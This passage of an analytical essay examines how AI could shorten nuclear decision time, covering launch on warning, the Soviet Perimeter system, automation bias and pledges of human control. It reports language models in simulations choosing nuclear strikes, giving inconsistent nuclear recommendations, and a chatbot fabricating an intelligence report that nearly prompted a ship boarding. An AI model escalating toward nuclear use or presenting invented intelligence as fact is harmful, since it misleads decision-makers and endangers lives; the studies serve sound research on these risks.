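The ability to recover from early losses affects how high leaders set the threshold for striking first, and the time available affects how well they can estimate *p*, the chance of an attack, before comparing it with that threshold. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 5 percent, and then software reports that the enemy is preparing one. If the software catches 90 percent of real preparations and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there are none, the chance is now about 49 percent. Leaders with a threshold of 80 percent can wait for a second, independent source. If that source is equally accurate and finds nothing,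 their estimate drops to 9 percent. Leaders with a threshold of 25 percent would also have been better off waiting, but if they think they have no time, they strike on the first report.

The rule leaves out other options, such as dispersing forces or calling the other side, and nobody knows the real values of *F* and *S*. Leaders also seem much more reluctant to strike first than the rule implies. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose title includes the claim that preemptive wars "almost never happen". Between two states with secure nuclear forces, starting a war is nearly as disastrous as being struck first, so even under the rule the threshold is close to 100 percent.

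### Horowitz's argument about speed

Horowitz applied this kind of fear to AI in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article on autonomous weapons. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject by the research organization GovAI, he focused on how these weapons may fight faster and leave people with less control over the battlefield.

Horowitz restated the argument in 2026. Militaries want AI partly so they can operate at "machine speed" and act before an opponent can respond. The opponent then fears losing a conventional war before its leaders have time to consider nuclear weapons. It changes its launch rules in peacetime in case its leaders never get to decide. Horowitz expects it to be tempted by launch on warning or pre-delegation. He accepts that very fast missiles could have a similar effect, but he thinks AI adds the temptation to trust software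 too much and hand it part of the judgment.

This argument requires only that governments fear losing quickly. A government that credited AI for the pace of the 2026 bombing of Iran might change its launch rules, even if AI contributed little to it. But Horowitz is forecasting, and he gives no example of a state that has changed its rules because of AI.

Launch on warning means firing before the enemy's weapons land. It protects missiles in known silos and leaves the decision with the national leader, but it gives that leader very little time to decide. An American president may have seven minutes or less, and under this policy a false alarm can start a nuclear war.

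Leaders should also need more certainty to launch on warning than to strike first, because launching on warning doesn't stop the missiles already in the air. Suppose a state's losses in a real attack are 160 if it waits and 140 if it launches before impact, while launching at a false alarm leads to losses of 40. Launching reduces losses by 20 if the alarm is real and adds 40 if it is false, so leaders should be at least 67 percent sure the attack is real, which is far more certainty than a single ambiguous alarm provides. Schelling's more general formula, which compares the loss from wrongly attacking with the loss from wrongly waiting, gives the same threshold.

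Pre-delegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the late 1950s, in case an attack cut them off from Washington. Pre-delegation makes killing the leader less useful to an attacker, but it also allows more people to start a nuclear war, and one of them may misjudge the situation or disobey.

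The danger of pre-delegation depends heavily on when a commander is allowed to fire. If the commander can fire only after nuclear explosions on home soil and a long silence from the capital, the arrangement could reduce the pressure on the leader, who no longer has to launch on a doubtful warning to ensure retaliation. If the commander can fire when about to lose the weapons, as Iran's missile commanders reportedly could in 2026, pre-delegation only shifts the pressure to act quickly from the leader to a commander who knows less.

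### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The best-known attempt to guarantee retaliation after a decapitation strike is Perimeter, a Soviet system also called Dead Hand. Former Soviet officers described it in interviews after the Cold War. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the idea was to activate it in a crisis. A network of sensors would then look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. It would then wait a set time, roughly 15 minutes to an hour, for an order to halt.

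In most accounts, if no answer came, the system would give launch authority to lower-ranking officers in a protected bunker. Rockets carrying radio transmitters would then send the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces.

Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz treats deployment as an open question in his 2026 article, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Moscow did deploy it. It may still be active in some form. If the officers in the bunker could refuse to pass on the launch order, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation combined with sensors, but it was much closer to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* if they were only supposed to relay the order.

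Perimeter followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI. It could have given Soviet leaders more time, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Its sensors were designed to detect explosions, which are harder to misidentify than distant launches. But an accidental explosion and a broken communications link during a crisis might have met the same conditions as an attack.

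Two American nuclear strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond. In their argument, AI is mainly the proposed solution to this problem rather than its cause.

### Reasons to expect more caution

Horowitz also gives reasons why states may not react this way. Nuclear war plans often start from a conventional war that is going badly, so planners have long had to allow for stress and short deadlines. Losing an army quickly also doesn't necessarily destroy the missiles that deter a nuclear attack. The second reason is persuasive where the nuclear forces are far from the fighting, but less so where the invasion that defeats the army would also overrun the launchers. Existing plans may not help either if they allow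 two weeks for a defeat that takes two days.

Leaders also like to keep control and generally avoid committing themselves in advance to escalation. Militaries want weapons that work, and nobody can test launch software against a real nuclear war, so a cautious military has good reason not to use it. Horowitz thinks this reply may be weaker in autocracies. A dictator who worries that officers will disobey, or turn their weapons on him, might prefer software because a launch would then depend on fewer people. He might equally refuse to give up any control to software, but Horowitz suspects that distrust of people could prove stronger over time.

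Horowitz gives the most weight to the third reply, that a state with a secure second-strike capability has little reason to hurry, even if it is losing a conventional war. He expects such states to keep older, slower nuclear procedures, and suggests that automation might tempt North Korea, or even Pakistan, more.

Russia shows that insecurity can lead a state to automate weapons even when it isn't seeking speed. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, as an answer to American missile defenses. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* calculates that at its reported top speed of 70 knots it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York. Poseidon suits a government that doubts its missiles will get through and can accept retaliating a couple of days after an attack. However, the two sides might agree to stop fighting while the weapon is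 still on its way.

### When one network serves both kinds of war

All three replies depend on the nuclear command system continuing to work during a conventional war. Horowitz acknowledges that it may not if conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. A satellite that warns of nuclear missiles may also track conventional ones, and a command post may send orders to both forces.

The US military is connecting these systems more closely. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a Pentagon plan to link sensors and commanders across the armed services and use AI to sort the incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, was still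 recommending a framework to guide the plan's successor and measure its progress, so the integration may be far from complete.

Suppose an enemy uses conventional weapons to destroy a radar and a communications hub so that its bombers can get through. Both also serve the defender's nuclear forces. Before the strike, the defender's leaders thought there was a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack. With *F* at 40 and *S* at 100, they would have struck first only if they had put that chance above 40 percent. A nuclear attack would also be likely to start with the loss of part of their warning system, so their estimate rises to 30 percent. They also fear that they will soon be unable to order retaliation, which raises *S* to 160 and lowers the threshold to 25 percent. Their estimate is now just above the threshold, so they would strike first.

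This weakens each reply. Plans for conventional defeat are of little use if they rely on communications that the defeat has destroyed. Leaders who want to keep control may lose it if they do nothing, which makes pre-delegation more attractive. Submarines may survive but never receive an order. AI could add to the danger by helping an attacker hit so many targets on the first day that nobody has time to notice which ones also serve nuclear forces, or to explain afterward that the strikes were not the start of a nuclear attack.

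Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that AI-enabled targeting could lead to attacks on nuclear-related sites, and says India made such an attack on Pakistan in 2025. His claim about India seems too strong if he means the strike on the Nur Khan air base, which is only near Pakistan's nuclear planning body. But Pakistani leaders had to guess what India was targeting.

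### Nuclear threats backed by a machine

A state might also automate its nuclear launch to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether this would work. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer could make the threat more believable, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching. The leader would give up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

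In the survey's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

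The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by over 13 points, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported defying Putin, depending on the version they read.

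The second study, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 respondents, used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would decide. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable. Its effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, who each saw both versions in random order. The earlier pattern was reversed, with support for defying Putin about nine points lower when the threat was automated, but members did not find that threat significantly more believable. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that on average they put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 39.1 percent with automation, 38.5 percent without it, and 34.3 percent after a vaguer threat.

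It is odd that politicians would back down from a threat they found no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a machine, and so wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The nine-point difference among 117 people also amounts to only about ten people.

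In the scenario, intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on, which removes what would probably be the biggest doubt in a real crisis. A real opponent might suspect a bluff or a hidden override. The studies are therefore decent evidence that an automated threat would impress people who believed it, but weak evidence that people would believe it. They still identify a motive for automation that secure submarines wouldn't remove. A state that wants to seize territory may choose to leave itself no time to decide, because that is what makes the threat frightening. An error in its early-warning system could then start the war the state was trying to avoid.

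### What pledges of human control leave open

The most common proposal for preventing this is a promise that people will stay in charge. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom made a similar commitment with it that July, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

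That makes four of the nine nuclear-armed states. Russia, whose history includes Perimeter, has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The agreement between Biden and Xi was only a statement, with no means of checking compliance, and Biden left office two months later.

Wider agreements are weaker still on human control of nuclear weapons. More than 40 countries had joined the United States in a political declaration on responsible military AI by November 2023, according to the online journal War on the Rocks, and Horowitz puts the number at 60 in 2026. An early draft of the declaration included a line on human control of nuclear weapons, but the endorsed version left it out. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but such resolutions don't bind governments.

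In September 2026, Kimball wrote that the principle of human control still had no agreed definitions or accountability, and that nuclear states had not held sustained talks on how to apply it. In July, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome asking governments to prevent reckless uses of AI in nuclear operations. Horowitz favors modest steps, such as an agreement to share information about autonomous systems, modeled on the one that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters at sea. He also notes that the main difficulty with any ban on automatic launch is that the states with the least secure forces have the most reason to refuse it.

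Even if all nine states signed a pledge and kept it, it would settle only who decides. A president who gets 30 seconds and approves the one option on the screen is still a human in the loop, as is an officer in a Perimeter bunker who can refuse to launch. The pledge would also allow launch on warning and pre-delegation to a human commander. Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if AI has shortened the time so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

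Williams wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. As of September 2026, adoption by all nuclear states was still a proposal. Unlike a pledge, a review could let reviewers run a false alarm through the real procedure, time each step, and find out how many minutes the leader gets and whether the second sensor is independent of the first. They could also trace which conventional networks the nuclear forces depend on. The findings would probably be secret, so they would do little to reassure a rival, but the state itself might fix the worst problems.

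Kimball also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would give leaders more time to decide than any rule about AI, because a president who plans to absorb an attack before responding doesn't have to decide before the missiles land. But a state can safely choose this only if it expects some of its nuclear forces to survive the attack.

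## How people and language models decide under a deadline

Before leaders can respond to a warning, somebody has to judge whether it is real. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, that was the job of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a land-based missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

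Real missiles would have needed about half an hour to arrive. Petrov later said that no rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every minute he used left his superiors with less time. After a few minutes he told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was far from certain, and he relaxed only after some 20 minutes had passed with no strike. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

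Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. The system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although this proved little so soon after a launch. His best reason was that the system reported only five missiles. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, since a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate.

A small number of missiles can be strong evidence of a malfunction. Suppose only one real first strike in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show only a few. An officer who thought a real attack and a malfunction were equally likely before counting the missiles should then be about 98 percent sure of a malfunction. Software could do the same calculation, but only if its designers had thought to treat the size of an attack as evidence.

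Petrov's case shows that an officer can reject a high-confidence computer warning within minutes, even at a tense time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. It can't show how often officers would reject one, and Petrov thought that a colleague on the same shift might have reported an attack. It also doesn't show that he prevented a war, although people often cite it as proof that a human in the loop does so. He could only pass on a report, and his superiors might have waited for the radars even if he had reported an attack. He was also lucky that the system was new, because an officer who had watched it work perfectly for ten years might have believed the warning.

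### Too much trust and too little

Two other incidents ended worse. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, after its captain considered the threat for less than four minutes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification.

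The Patriot crew made an error of commission, a form of automation bias in which people act on a machine's wrong advice. Automation bias also causes errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgment. Time was short in all three cases, but the Patriot crew wrongly trusted the machine, the *Vincennes* crew wrongly distrusted it, and Petrov was right to distrust it, so a short deadline evidently doesn't push everyone in the same direction.

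More accurate software doesn't remove the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a warning program is wrong 10 percent of the time and its operators catch 80 percent of its errors, so 2 percent of its reports mislead them. A better program is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but its operators check less carefully and catch only 20 percent of its errors, so 1.6 percent of its reports mislead them. The fivefold drop in errors reduces the number of misleading reports by only a fifth.

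People also can't be suspicious of a machine if they don't know one was involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, described an American intelligence report from that spring, which said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other.

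Officials stopped the operation after taking a closer look at the intelligence, when armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that it could have led to human extinction. That seems too strong, because a boarding is several decisions away from a nuclear war and China might only have protested. The case does show that checking works when there is time for it. A cargo ship presumably stays within reach for hours or days, whereas Petrov had only minutes to decide.

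### A test with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues tested how often future officers follow bad advice from AI. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take an online test, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. They selected these 702 from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, keeping only those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

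Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds without a time limit, then ten real rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

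The main comparison included only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
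| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. Practice scores could have explained it, since the public did barely better than chance in practice and so had more reason to defer. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 percent), while the public made almost no distinction.

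The figures for distrust are much less convincing. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. Their comparison seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, because it covers roughly as many rounds as all the easier ones with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and then got correct advice was counted as having rejected it. This would explain why almost half of all rounds were classed as distrust. The study is probably weak evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

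The experiment by Kahn and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Every real round had a time limit, and the harder rounds both shortened it and hid more of the aircraft, so either change could have affected performance. Kahn and colleagues report no separate effect for the 7-second and 10-second limits. A proper test would give two groups the same pictures and advice, but allow one group a minute to decide.

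Even so, this is useful evidence that training can reduce automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. They acknowledge that they can't prove West Point's training was the cause. The cadets were students, the public took the test three years earlier, and nobody died if a participant misidentified a plane. The cadets could also see the plane, while an officer who receives a list of 1,000 targets often has nothing comparable to check the advice against. And at Minab, commanders under pressure reportedly bypassed a correct warning from their software, a kind of error the study can't measure well.

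### When the information is accurate

Unlike the cadets, whose task had a right answer, a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons has to weigh consequences, and more accurate information may not be enough. Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October, that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information and amplifying known weaknesses in human judgment, even with people formally in charge.

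One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. Another is that an urgent, easily imagined goal, such as saving one's own troops, leads people to neglect larger but more remote consequences, such as a global famine after a nuclear war.

Slovic and Lin support this with an experiment from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and without further American military deaths. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, and 27.6 percent still did when it would kill 2 million.

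The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, so the comparison helped people take the numbers seriously. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Marketing researchers know well that a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more attractive. Software that drafts options for a commander could have the same effect by adding a terrible option, even if it made no errors.

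The experiment supports Slovic and Lin's claim that accurate information can mislead, but it involved no AI, and they mention no time limit. Their claim that AI makes this worse therefore rests on argument. They point out that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. In their example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation, a meaning that the data don't contain.

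The opposite argument is that AI can reduce the load. Suppose 300 reports arrive in an hour and an aide can read 60. An aide who picks at random has a 20 percent chance of reading the one that matters. Software that puts this report in the top 60 nine times out of ten raises the chance to 90 percent. The leader hears about fewer things and has more time to consider each, which is why Horowitz thinks AI could allow more careful decisions. But the tenth case is an error of omission, in which neither the aide nor the leader knows that anything is missing.

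AI seems to lighten the load in many ordinary staff tasks, where reading and sorting take up most of the time. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) writes that AI gives commanders a better picture of the situation and speeds up operations, but adds invented or misclassified information to decisions that stress and short timelines already make less reliable. Whether the load falls depends on who controls the flow of information. A president has less to read if a staff uses AI to send three pages instead of 30, but more if ten agencies each use it to send twice as many reports.

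Extra time alone would also not prevent psychic numbing, since people who were apparently in no hurry showed it too. Seeing the alternatives together changed their minds. A decision-support system could show every nuclear option beside a non-nuclear one, with the long-term deaths included, though someone would still have to choose which options to show.

### Language models as national leaders

If staffs ask language models for options, the models' own tendencies matter too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

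On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of these actions without numbers. To represent accidents, the program had a small probability of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

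Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline that the models knew about.

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in deadline games | Used nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2, both after accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1, by choice |

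(The wins leave out games against a copy. The last two columns count both sides of those games, and "used" means at least tactical nuclear weapons. Payne gives these rates as percentages.)

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 percent of the games. The rate of nuclear use was lower but still very high by any historical standard. Threats mostly failed, since the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

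Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began through the accident rule, which is the focus of *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study on an online forum. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of these games and a broad nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both to all-out war. Both choices were already severe, but accidents could only escalate a conflict, so the rule pushed every game in that direction.

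GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between the two kinds of game. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. A split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

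Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be separated from the effect of the stories that came with them. Being told that its regime may fall could lead a model to escalate whether or not the game ends on turn 20. Separating the two effects would require running the same story with and without a deadline.

A deadline in these games also means something different from a short decision window. GPT-5.2 had as much opportunity to reason on the last turn as on the first. What ran out was the chance to reverse a defeat, because the result became final when the game ended. The games therefore bear more on the recovery claim than on the time claim. GPT-5.2's behavior fits the idea that a player who expects a loss to be permanent takes much bigger risks, even with plenty of time to think. (It fits less well for Claude, which escalated to about the same level in both kinds of game.)

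### Asking the same question again

In the most cited earlier study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let language models control several invented countries. Most models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Payne used newer models and a more elaborate game, and got broadly similar results.

A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), had less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about nuclear escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

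In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The rate at which they chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, also Chinese. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers, and Claude never did.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the gap between their results needs explaining. Part of the reason is that a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If turns are independent, a model that makes a nuclear threat on 15 percent of them will make at least one in about 93 percent of games. That is close to Payne's figure for nuclear signals, so the two studies may agree on threats. A model that uses a nuclear weapon on 2 percent of turns will do so in about 28 percent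 of games, but Payne's models did so in 64 to 86 percent, so repetition can't explain the whole gap. The rest presumably comes from having an opponent who also escalates, a winner at the end, a longer list of nuclear actions, and the accident rule.

The benchmark also weakens Payne's finding that models never back down, because Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers to the escalation scenarios. However, choosing not to escalate is easier than conceding to an enemy who is winning, and the benchmark used a different version of Gemini than Payne did.

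The most worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 percent of prompts, and most of its nuclear answers came from those prompts.

A shortage of time could do real harm here. If an aide asks the question five times and gets two nuclear threats and three refusals to escalate, the aide learns that the model has no firm answer. An aide who has one minute and asks only once has a 40 percent chance of seeing only a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, with a fluent explanation and no sign that another attempt would probably have produced a different answer. Running the question five times at once would take hardly any longer, but someone has to set this up before the crisis.

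### What this says about advice to real leaders

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said, in some form, that humans will keep control of nuclear use. This count uses a looser standard than the formal pledges made by four states. In all seven, a language model would at most help prepare assessments and options, so the question is what advice it would give in a real office.

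Small changes in a prompt can change a model's recommendation. In the benchmark, models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States in the same situations. That may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Another researcher, Touchent, found a difference that is harder to defend: some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A frightened official would probably tell a model that the state's survival was at risk and mention a strategic nuclear strike. Adding one sentence on each of these points increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by eight percentage points and GPT's and GLM's by about four. The other five models showed no significant change.

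Payne's prompts were more dramatic. He gave the leaders personality traits, such as a taste for risk, and in some scenarios he told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A model that then acts boldly may be acting out the prompt, which wouldn't reveal much about how it would advise a real leader.

Scoring and the available choices also shape what the models do. Payne's games had a winner, while a real nuclear war may have none. The benchmark had no right answers and left out sensible choices such as asking an ally or waiting for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. If a simulation forces a choice, researchers can't learn from it whether a model would have advised its leader to wait.

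No lives or countries were at stake in these simulations. Human players in war games don't face real stakes either, but they have careers, families and an understanding of what it means for a city to burn. It isn't clear which way this difference biases the results. A model might escalate because it treats the crisis as a game, and might be more cautious if it had evidence that the crisis was real. It might also treat a real emergency as an exercise. Researchers can't settle this by making the prompts more realistic, because a model can still treat them as a test.

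Neither study included a human baseline. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were more aggressive than the experts. But all these studies tested specific model versions, which companies replace every few months.

The largest gap is that neither kind of experiment tests how people use AI advice in a military crisis. Payne and Jensen's team measured what models choose when no person decides whether to act on the answer. Kahn and colleagues measured whether people accept advice about the shape of an airplane's wing. A study closer to the real problem would give officers a changing crisis, an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and either five minutes or an hour to decide, then compare their decisions with those of officers who had no AI. Jensen and colleagues list research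 on people and models working together among the studies still to be done.

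## How strategic-stability analysts test the claims and what they conclude

The West Point experiment tested one small decision many times. Nobody can do that with a nuclear crisis, and there is no public record of leaders relying on AI advice in a real one. Analysts therefore reason from assumptions, interview insiders, or have people play out an invented crisis.

### What arguments, interviews and games can show

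Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, uses the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 as a warning, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). Trading programs reacted to one another so fast that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes. If two armies let their software respond to each other's moves in the same way, a "flash war" could escalate before anybody understood it. This argument shows what could happen if armies made that choice, but not that any army would. The comparison also doesn't hold for recovery, because share prices were back up within the hour, while ships sunk in a war would be permanently lost.

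Analysts can still use argument to identify a mechanism that others have missed. Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear nonproliferation, told Keating to imagine American forces trying to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed missile from thousands of miles away. The launch fails, and AI battle-management software reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. Herzog thinks China could then have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether it is under nuclear attack.

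The software has given China less time to decide by choosing a closer launcher, so AI can shorten a missile's flight time without making the missile faster. A human officer might also have chosen the submarine, but software that ranks weapons by time to strike would presumably choose it every time, unless its designers had made it count the risk of escalation against a weapon.

Interviews show what experienced people believe. Those beliefs matter because a government that fears losing quickly may loosen its launch rules even if the fear is mistaken. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how fast a future war would be, since the people interviewed haven't seen one.

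Wargames show what people do when an opponent surprises them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told the institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. By that definition, simulations with language models are not wargames, and War on the Rocks points out that they provide data about language models. One game with people can show that a chain of events is possible, but to learn whether AI caused it, researchers have to run the game many times and change only the role of AI.

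### A game with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, draws on a single exploratory game. Players managed a conventional conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. They signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy these systems had, since a ship that will fire without human approval is a more serious threat than one whose crew has to wait for orders.

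The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This is the most direct support from any of these games for the claim that military AI shortens decision time, but no comparison game gave the same players slower weapons. The result shows that such escalation can happen, but not how often it would. If the players raised the autonomy settings to impress each other, the danger also came partly from their own choices.

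Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. That would make speed more harmful. An officer with an hour to spare can ask whether a ship's retreat is a peace offer, but two automatic systems may fire several more times in that hour.

### A rival whose AI is known or unknown

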